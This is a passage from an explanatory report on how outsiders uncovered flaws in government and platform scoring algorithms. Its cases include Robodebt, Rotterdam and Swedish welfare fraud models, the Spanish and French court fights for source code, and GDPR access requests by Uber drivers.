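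The lawyers had shown that the debts were unlawful, but it took the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, to establish who had known. The commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that officials later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

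Access to the program's code would have added little, because anyone with a disputed letter could work out the formula. The important missing document was the legal advice, which is outside-the-box material.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine learning model that it had built with the consultancy Accenture. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It ran these facts through 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. A small error could cost someone part or all of their benefit.

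The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was the first to warn about the model in public. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that the model could produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy, which can stand in for origin. It also found that people could not see what part the algorithm played in their being called in. Within days FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, asked the city council to stop profiling residents. The city suspended the model later that year and has attributed the decision to internal tests that found bias it could not remove.

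Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had meanwhile begun asking governments across Europe for such systems, and it later published its findings with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam willingly disclosed the source code used to build the model, the list of variables and their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But without the finished model, the reporters could not calculate anyone's score.

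The city withheld the model file for about a year because it feared people would learn how to cheat. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts an appeal hearing in September 2022 at which the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand it over. The reporters believe they would not have obtained it without also negotiating outside the formal procedure.

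Citing privacy, Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent the reporters charts of each variable instead. The web page that held the charts also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and later asked the reporters to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis and planned to delete it after publication. The data did not include the column that recorded whether each person had broken the rules.

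The reporters used the model and the records to compare the scores of real groups, such as men and women. They also changed one characteristic at a time, for example by scoring everyone once as a man and once as a woman. They flagged the top tenth of scores, as the city did.

When the reporters changed only language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Changing only sex made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. People with money problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them, although this comparison did not hold other characteristics constant. Parents appeared among the flagged at 1.7 times their share of the data, but the figure fell to 1.09 when they changed only whether someone had a child. Most of that gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

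The reporters also combined traits and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Disadvantages can add up that much in this model, but the gap is not typical, because the reporters built the profile partly from traits they already knew raised the score.

Age affected the scores more than any other variable, and the model penalised young people most by giving them the highest scores. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Nobody could have discovered this shortage from the scores alone. The code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never run it.

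The reporters could not establish how often the model was wrong about each group. Some difference in scores would be expected if young claimants broke the rules more often, but nobody could check whether they did without data on outcomes. In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

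### Sweden's social insurance agency

The reporters in Sweden obtained far less of the system, but they had the outcome data that was missing in Rotterdam. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, had used machine learning since 2013 to score benefit applicants. One of its models covered payments to parents who stay at home with a sick child. A high score automatically triggered an investigation, which could delay payment.

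Starting in October 2021, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked the agency for information. The agency refused to release the code, the input variables or even the number of people it had flagged. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and it told them these were confidential.

The inspectorate that supervises the agency had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat people equally, a finding that the agency rejected. The reporters asked the inspectorate for the underlying data and got it, although the agency had refused to release the same data. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes a dataset of 6,129 investigations from 2017, with outcomes and the characteristics of the people concerned. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the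 agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

The random cases were valuable because they showed how often each group made mistakes when no model had chosen whom to check. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the comparison group's.

| | Selected by the model | Flagged despite having made no mistake | Flag turned out to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
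| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree, compared with a degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

As in the dispute over COMPAS, each side can cite different figures: flags on people with a foreign background were right more often, which supports the agency, but the first two columns support its critics. The evidence of unfair treatment is stronger for women, who did worse in all three columns and made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. All of this evidence concerns 2017, and the agency has refused to release later fairness tests.

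When the reporters published in November 2024, the agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being selected for investigation was no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. Lighthouse Reports (2024) points out that investigations are invasive and delay payments. It also reports that the agency's own data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020.

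Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 and cited the Lighthouse article in its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. Försäkringskassan stopped using the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case that November because the risks had ceased, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. Its June 2026 report to the government, *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans*, lists improved checks that use information from employers.

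IMY has since begun inspecting another agency, the public employment service. Lund (2026) reported on 5 November, in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, that IMY is examining how the service uses AI to assess jobseekers for a support programme.

### How far the cases generalise

These four systems are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says it sent more than 100 requests and made Rotterdam the centrepiece because of the access the city gave, not because its model was especially novel. Other cities may have run worse models and released nothing, and systems that work well rarely become scandals. The cases therefore cannot show how common such faults are or how often an audit by outsiders would find one.

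Officials as well as outsiders found faults in these systems. Auditors warned about Rotterdam's model, an inspectorate criticised Sweden's and government lawyers objected to Robodebt, all before the public knew much. In other cases, the system's owner found the problem. Wills reports in *Sweden* that staff at the Swedish employment service investigated a system after it failed to generate expected letters, and concluded that 10% to 15% of its decisions were probably wrong. In Britain, an internal assessment by the welfare department in February 2024 found disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed. Amsterdam shelved its Smart Check model after its own pilot showed bias.

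Many owners do not look for faults, though. *Algoritmes getoetst*, a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that the organisations it examined did not check their algorithms for errors that could make outcomes differ between people. Owners can also fail to act on internal findings. The Swedish agency kept its model for about seven years after the inspectorate's report, and the Australian government launched Robodebt despite its lawyers' advice. In these cases, outside access probably mattered most because it made what some officials already knew harder to ignore.

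Parts of a faulty system can also stay hidden for years. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a fraud detection system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. A decade later, Tony Paris, a lawyer for some of them, told Feathers (*It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*) that he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

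The table compares the four cases. It counts the time to exposure from the year in which each system or its pilot began.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Rotterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the system worked | A model scored applications; officials and fixed rules selected others | Spread annual wages evenly over the year to calculate debts | A model ranked all recipients by 315 variables | A model scored applicants and triggered investigations |
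| Who noticed the fault | Parents and their lawyer, then the Ombudsman, journalists and other official bodies | Government lawyers, then claimants, a tribunal member and legal aid | City auditors, then reporters | The inspectorate, then reporters |
| Access | Parents: their own letters and files. Institute: records on all recipients | Claimants: letters and payslips. Royal Commission: internal documents and witnesses | Reporters: code, model and leaked training data, but no outcomes | Reporters: outcomes of 6,129 investigations, but no code or model |
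| Time to exposure | About 7 years to the parliamentary report | About 4 years to the government's concession | 4 years to the auditors' warning, 6 to the reporters' tests | 5 years to the inspectorate's report, 11 to the reporters' findings |
| What followed | Government resigned; burden of proof shifted to the tax authority | Refunds, a court settlement and a Royal Commission | City suspended the model before the reporters could run it, and later accepted their findings | Agency withdrew the model; regulator closed the case without ruling on its legality |

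## What can freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits obtain?

Rotterdam took about a year to hand over its model, and Sweden's insurance agency never released its own. In Spain and France, similar requests for the code of welfare systems reached the countries' highest courts.

### How a request proceeds

The legal-aid clinic in the invented city would start by writing to the benefits office. FOI laws mostly cover records that already exist, so the clinic should request specific documents rather than ask questions. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights association, did this well when it asked the national family-benefit fund for its scoring formula. It requested the name, bands, thresholds and estimated weight of every input variable.

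The office then has a set time to answer, often about a month. It can release everything, release part, or refuse and cite an exemption. Many laws treat silence as a refusal. The clinic can take a refusal to a review body. Spain's Transparency Council can order an authority to release documents, while its French counterpart, CADA, only gives an opinion. If either side rejects the outcome, the dispute goes to court, where it can last for years.

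| Exemption | Usual argument for secrecy | What it tends to block |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property and trade secrets | Others could copy the program | Source code, a supplier's documents |
| Security | Attackers could find weaknesses | Source code, system architecture |
| Prevention of offences | People could learn how to avoid checks | Variables, weights and thresholds in current use |
| Personal data | Records could identify individuals | Training data, case files |
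| Internal deliberation | Officials need to give frank advice | Legal advice, drafts, internal tests |

For many of these exemptions, the authority has to identify a likely harm, which the review body or court weighs against the public interest in disclosure. The outcome depends largely on how much proof of harm that body or court requires. An authority can also answer that it does not hold the document, for instance because a supplier keeps the code.

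### BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to an electricity company, which checks whether they qualify using BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry for ecological transition. BOSCO only applies the eligibility rules and makes no predictions, so each answer is legally right or wrong.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit that does journalism and campaigns for open government, had built an online eligibility calculator. Electricity companies then turned down people who were eligible according to the calculator. Either Civio had misread the rules or BOSCO was applying them wrongly.

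In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. It complained to the Transparency Council that November, and in February 2019 the council upheld part of the complaint. The ministry had to release a set of test cases and a functional analysis, which describes what the program is supposed to do, but it could withhold the source code.

Those documents were enough for Civio to report in 2019 that BOSCO refused some people who were entitled to the discount, including people on widow's pensions. When a program only applies rules, a reader can find errors without the code by comparing the specification with the regulation line by line. But programmers can also make mistakes when turning a correct specification into code, and Civio could not check for those.

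A central administrative court dismissed Civio's case in December 2021, and the National High Court rejected its appeal in 2024. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to decide whether the ministry had to release the code. It ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 (judgment 1119/2025).

The government had relied on two exemptions, one of them for intellectual property. The judges accepted that the law can protect source code, but held that the authority must still weigh that protection against the right of access. Weighing the two was easier here than it often is, because the ministry owned BOSCO and no supplier stood to lose sales.

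On security, the state relied on a report from the National Cryptologic Centre, which warned that publication would expose weaknesses in a program connected to databases of personal information. The court weighed this risk against the security benefits of outside scrutiny, which it said gives an administration an incentive to design secure software and helps it find flaws.

In *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, Civio takes the judgment to cover any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That may be optimistic, because a later court could follow the same reasoning and still protect a private supplier's program or a score that selects people for fraud checks. But another administration, Madrid's city government, calls the judgment especially relevant in its report on access to source code (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025).

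It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over the code. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio celebrates the right to look for further errors and links to the documents from the lawsuit, but these do not include the code, and Civio describes no findings from it. The errors known to the public so far come from the papers released in 2019.

### The French family-benefit score

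France's family-benefit fund, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households each month. Since about 2010, it has used a risk score to help choose which households to check. The score estimates how likely a household is to have been overpaid by at least €600 over a period of six months or more. Most such overpayments are mistakes. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports that 7% of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

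CNAF nevertheless refused La Quadrature du Net's request for the formula in use, citing the exemption for preventing offences. CADA agreed with the refusal in December 2022, because checks prompted by the score can uncover fraud even if the score is not designed to detect it. In March 2023 CNAF released partial copies of two older versions of the formula, from 2010 and 2014.

With the weights from those versions, La Quadrature du Net could invent households, score them and change one circumstance at a time. Its analysis, published in November 2023, found that low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum-income benefit raised the score. The 2014 version also raised it after a recent divorce, separation or bereavement, and used the number of days a claimant had logged in to the fund's website. CNAF had replaced the 2014 version in late 2019, so nobody outside could tell how much of this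 was still true.

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make CNAF abandon the score. They argue that it discriminates against groups such as single mothers, uses more personal data than its purpose justifies, and amounts to an automated decision that EU data protection law forbids. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and a single mothers' movement, joined them in November 2025.

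The claimants had never seen the formula they were challenging, so their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, asked the judges in his *Mémoire en réplique* to order CNAF to produce the current code, and to treat the allegations as established if it refused. In October 2025, France's equality ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, told the court that it could not require the claimants to produce details of the current model when they had no means of obtaining them. She also considered that their evidence was strong enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination and that CNAF had failed to rebut it. If the court agrees, the secrecy that CNAF won under FOI law could count against it in the discrimination case.

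### Evidence from the lawsuit

The lawsuit produced figures that the original request had not. In its defence of February 2025, CNAF submitted a table showing how often it checked households within 12 months of scoring them. It had checked 28% of those with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 63% of those above 0.9. CNAF argued that its staff decide whom to check, since they left more than a third of the highest scorers unchecked. The claimants pointed out that the share checked rose steadily with the score. Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee support their position, recording that staff check almost everyone in the top 1%.

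The most useful document was an internal CNAF study from October 2025. CNAF had given it to the ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit, and the claimants submitted it to the court that December. The table uses the figures for the 2018 model, the version then in use, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes them.

| Household | Share of all claimant households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by the score |
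|---|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receives the minimum-income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

CNAF has told the court that its own study is not reliable or significant. The plaintiffs answer that the study covers every benefit claimant in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the gaps. They seem to be right about that, but the study shows only whom CNAF checked, not whether the checks were justified.

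*Modèle DMDE 2018*, another CNAF document, is an undated table of the model's variables. It includes results from the randomly chosen files CNAF used to build the model. In those files, 18.7% of single-parent families had an overpayment of the kind the model is meant to detect, compared with 6.6% of couples with children. An accurate score would therefore select single parents more often than couples with children.

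It would not necessarily select them as often as CNAF did. The table implies an average of about 11% across all households, so single parents had such overpayments about 1.7 times as often as the average household. Yet their share of the checks was three times their share of all households. Ranking has this effect even when the score is accurate, because a modest difference between groups grows when an office checks only the very top of the list. CNAF acknowledges this and notes that more checks would reach households further down the list. The judges have to decide whether the law permits such a concentration of checks.

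### What one odds ratio does to a claimant

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code and weights of a new model it was introducing that month. Five days later, it was still arguing before the Conseil d'État that the scoring code should stay secret, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*.

The new model leaves out sex, nationality, address and how often people contact the fund. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each household circumstance and converts the total into a probability. CNAF publishes each weight as an odds ratio, the number by which a circumstance multiplies the odds of an overpayment when everything else stays the same.

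One of the larger odds ratios, 2.1, applies to households with a child over 19. CNAF explains that children of that age are more likely to have earnings that the family forgets to declare. Take a household that would otherwise have a probability of 18%, which is the share of CNAF's random sample that had such an overpayment. Its odds are 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22. The child raises them to

0.22 × 2.1 ≈ 0.46,

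and the new probability is 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or about 32%.

The probability has risen by a factor of about 1.75, not 2.1. The gap depends on the starting probability: a household at 2% would go to 4.1%, while one at 60% would go to 76%. In the reading note to its 2018 table, CNAF overstates the effect by treating an odds ratio of 1.6 as making an overpayment 1.6 times as probable.

The real calculation uses two formulas. The odds ratio of 2.1 comes from the formula for months in which CNAF filled in claimants' income declarations for them, a practice that began in most of France in March 2025. The formula for earlier months gives the same child an odds ratio of 1.5, which would raise 18% to about 25%. CNAF averages the two results, weighted by the number of months each formula covers. At the start of January 2026, with 14 months under the older formula and 10 under the newer one, the household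 would score about 28%.

The two odds ratios differ even though they describe the same child. The older formula has a variable for what the children do, such as studying. The newer one drops it, so the child's age probably picks up some of that effect there. A single odds ratio can therefore mislead a reader who does not have the rest of the formula.

The household also cannot tell from its score whether to expect an inspector. Local offices work from lists that put the highest scores first, and the score at which checks stop varies by office. To predict a check, the household would need the scores of everyone else in the area.

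### The version in dispute

The claimants had challenged the 2018 model, which CNAF was now retiring. La Quadrature du Net asked for that model on 28 January 2026, and the claimants had no reply when they filed their brief two days later. The court had told them that written arguments would close at the end of the month.

CNAF's undated table now gives the old weights. They include an odds ratio of 1.6 for claimants from outside the EU, so the model had used nationality directly for about six years. That helps the claimants, but the table also corrects them on one point. La Quadrature du Net (2026) had listed disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. For most households receiving the allowance for disabled adults, the 2018 model had an odds ratio of 0.5, which lowered it. The claimants had presumably relied on the older code. (The table needs some care too: it puts the share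 of families with an overpayment at 788% in one row.)

La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the court finds the old model unlawful, CNAF could reply that it no longer uses that model. The claimants have prepared for this by asking the court, as a fallback, to end the scoring from January 2026 on the ground that the new model also discriminates.

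Even the complete code for the score would not explain why many of the checks took place. In 2024 the score prompted 46% of CNAF's on-site checks, and the rest had other origins, such as inconsistencies in a file or reports from other bodies. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought a separate case about checks that the police request. It says that there are several thousand of these a year and that the police need to give no reason beyond suspicion to request one.

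### Britain and Colombia

In Britain, an FOI request produced an evaluation instead of code. The Department for Work and Pensions has a model that looks for fraud in claims for advance payments of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal assessment from February 2024 found disparities in the model, and the department gave that assessment to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The *Guardian* reported the contents in December 2024.

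The department withheld much of the detail, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation or see exactly which groups fared worse. But its analysts had used records of real claimants, so a group that wants to know whether a system treats people unequally may do best to request any existing internal test first.

In March 2020 the Colombian government launched CoronApp, a mobile app for tracking COVID-19 symptoms and informing the public. The state agency responsible for the software refused a citizen's request for the source code. He brought a *tutela*, a simplified legal action for protecting constitutional rights that doesn't require a lawyer. In judgment T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court held that the right of access to public information covered the code and that the agency had not justified keeping the code secret. It ordered the agency to release the code.

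The Colombian court reached much the same result as Spain's, through a procedure that an individual can afford. But the judgment came almost five years after the app's launch, and Colombia's health emergency had ended in 2022. The code may show what the app could collect from a phone, but not what officials did with the data.

### Delay, cost and private systems

Civio waited seven years from its request to a favourable judgment, and people were applying for the electricity discount throughout. In France, the weights of the 2018 model were never public while it was in use. An authority that updates a model every few years can always be one version ahead of the people trying to inspect it, even if it acts in good faith. A request would stay useful for longer if it also covered future versions, but FOI laws generally cover only documents that exist at the time of the request.

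Court cases also favour organisations with money and patience. Civio lost twice before it won, and the French claimants have so far filed at least three long briefs. A tenants' union with no legal staff would probably have stopped after the first refusal, but it can use what others obtain. Civio has published the files from its case so that others can reuse them, and anyone can now run CNAF's formula on a hypothetical family.

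FOI law mostly does not cover private companies, so it does not help a worker whose employer rates staff with purchased software, or a tenant screened by a private landlord. BOSCO and the French score were favourable cases because both belonged to public bodies. When a public body buys a system, it may not hold the code, and the supplier can claim trade secrets.

A lawsuit can sometimes restrict the use of a secret algorithm even if it doesn't produce the code. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a formula from the software company SAS, which treated it as a trade secret. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go ahead because teachers had no way to check their scores. The teachers never received a formula they could test, but the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody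 could verify.

When an authority publishes its code, requesters should next ask for results. CNAF plans to measure how often its new model leads to checks on different groups, including by sex, nationality, disability and family situation, and to compare the model's performance with random selection. It has promised to share its monitoring indicators with its ethics committee but has not committed to publishing them.

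## What can people learn from their own data?

Unlike FOI requests, subject access requests generally apply to private companies as well as public bodies. The right to make them comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept similar rules when it left the EU.

### What the GDPR lets a person demand

Article 15 entitles people to know whether an organisation is using their data and, if so, to get a copy. A claimant at the benefits office in the invented city could ask for every field the program used and for the score itself, because the right also covers data the organisation has generated.

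People subject to automated decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. This right is tied to Article 22, which in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is allowed if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

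An organisation can therefore try to avoid explaining a decision by arguing that a human made it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument when a woman whose loan application had failed asked for her data. It gave her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. By that argument, nobody owed her an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

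In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that selects people for checks. Staff at the French family-benefit fund left more than a third of the highest scorers unchecked, so the fund's score determined the outcome less closely than SCHUFA's credit score did. A court would also have to accept that being investigated affects someone about as seriously as being refused a loan.

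### How much explanation, and what about trade secrets?

The second case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough, yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check the agency's answer, she needed the formula, her value on each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule.

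In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data, clearly enough for her to contest the result. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, and neither would a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

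The benefits office could meet that standard by telling a claimant, "Your score was 74. Without the change of address it would have been 46." This helps someone whose address is wrong, but it gives an auditor only a single black-box test that the office chose. If the clinic collected fifty such explanations, it could probably work out several of the weights.

A company that objects to access because it would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance.

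Under this procedure, the company no longer makes the decision, but the person still has to get the case before an authority or a court. The Austrian woman won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

### Why one file is not enough

Even a complete file seldom reveals discrimination. A claimant born abroad may learn that she scored 74 and why, but not how often the program flags people born in the country. She would need other people's files for that, and she has no right to request them. But claimants can each request their own file and give the clinic a copy.

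People under investigation have more reason to take part. Suppose two in five flagged claimants join, but only one in ten of the others do.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants who join | 120 | 160 |
| Other claimants who join | 170 | 760 |
| Flagged, as a share of those who join | 41% | 17% |
| Flagged, as a share of all claimants | 15% | 5% |

The pooled files exaggerate how often the office flags people, and show a gap of 24 percentage points instead of 10. But the odds ratio, which the Dutch human rights institute used for childcare benefits, comes out right:

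(120 ÷ 170) ÷ (160 ÷ 760) ≈ 3.4,

the same as for all 10,000 claimants. Volunteers' files can thus show how unequal the treatment is even if they cannot show how common flags are.

This works only if being flagged raises the chance of joining equally in both groups. If flagged immigrants stay away because they fear for their residence permits, the clinic will underestimate the gap. A small pool can also show a gap by chance.

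Sending hundreds of requests takes organisation. In France, the website Espace de droits offers benefit claimants tools for requesting data and explanations. It is backed by the associations Changer de Cap, Fondation pour le Logement and Fondation Amnesty International France.

### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have taken this route furthest. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported members of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), in cases against Uber and its competitor Ola. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

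In 2021 a district court ordered both companies to hand over more data. But Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the two organisations objected that drivers had to prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand an explanation. That is hard to prove without the information they were asking for.

The appeal court ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One involved four drivers whom Uber had dismissed, another involved six who wanted data from Uber, and the third involved three who wanted data from Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, the drivers in the Uber data case asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their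 "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips.

The court granted most of these requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). It treated several of the companies' practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers. Uber argued that its staff reviewed dismissals, but the judges considered this review little more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision. Uber had to tell the dismissed drivers which factors had counted and, at an aggregate level, how much weight each had.

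Uber complied only in part. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had sufficiently explained one driver's dismissal but not those of two others, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says that Uber had given these two more detail about the human review, which the appeal court had already rejected, and nothing meaningful about the profiling. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. It is unclear whether Ola complied.

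In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over the case and in August 2026 fined Uber €825 million for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* traces the investigation to efforts by the Swiss group PersonalData.io to help French drivers seek data about such decisions.

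Uber said it would appeal. It told Sterling that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

### What Uber drivers' records showed about pay

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used access requests to study a pay system rather than single decisions. The Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, which had drivers' signed permission to request and receive their data. They obtained files from 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

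Drivers helped choose what to measure. At a session with 15 of them, one recalled a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing" in Britain, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could no longer see the fare in their earnings reports, but the data they requested still included it.

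The files were hard to use. Each response came as 40 to 45 files with no trip IDs, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time. For the year before the change, the fare field did not contain what passengers had paid. The researchers therefore could not calculate Uber's share for that period and had to compare later trips with those from before February 2022.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
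|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. An employment tribunal had counted waiting time as work, but Uber does not.

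Uber's public position is that its share has stayed stable. In a statement that Binns and colleagues quote, a spokesman said that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week". The mean supports Uber. The median is higher because Uber loses money on some trips, where it pays the driver more than the passenger paid, and these pull the mean down. Uber also took a larger share of expensive fares, and on some trips it kept more than half. (Its own calculation leaves out passenger discounts and third-party fees, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable.)

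Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues also report that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. They don't say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase may be much smaller.

The claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay very poorly, which fits the drivers' complaints. But in the same results, models trained on trips from 2017 or 2019 explained about 83% of the variation in 2024 pay. If dynamic pricing had made earlier experience useless, those models should have failed too.

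The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and were somewhat younger than British private-hire drivers overall. All their data arrived after October 2023, when dynamic pricing was already in place, so drivers whose pay had fallen may have been more likely to volunteer. That could inflate the number of drivers who appear to have lost pay. It probably distorts the figures on Uber's share less, because drivers could not see that share on each trip, so it is unlikely to have led them to join.

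The study also cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Uber was recruiting at the same time, and more drivers competing for the same passengers would wait longer between trips under any pricing system.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a collective court claim in Amsterdam over automated pay-setting, on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain. Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust the price it offers for a trip based on an individual driver's behaviour, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The Oxford data cannot show whether this is true, because it includes the trips drivers made but not what Uber would have offered another driver for the same trip.

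### Data donation

People can also share records without making a legal request. In data donation, users give a research project their logs, such as a download of their account history. Donation is quicker than an access request and works in countries without a general right of access, but the project gets only what the service lets users see or export.

*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool of this kind for drivers in the United States. A drivers' organisation recruited participants by email, through a WhatsApp group and at the local airport, and 45 people shared data on 76,625 rides. The average passenger paid $24.71, of which the driver received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. Organisers used the results to campaign for a bill. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip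 before they accept it.

The selection problem is at least as serious here, because the drivers came from one organisation that was campaigning on the issue. The figures show what these 45 drivers earned, but the average driver may have earned more or less.

### Rights for workers' representatives

A union that relies on access requests needs permission from every worker, and then has to work out how the system operates from their files. Labour law can instead require the employer to describe the system to the union directly.

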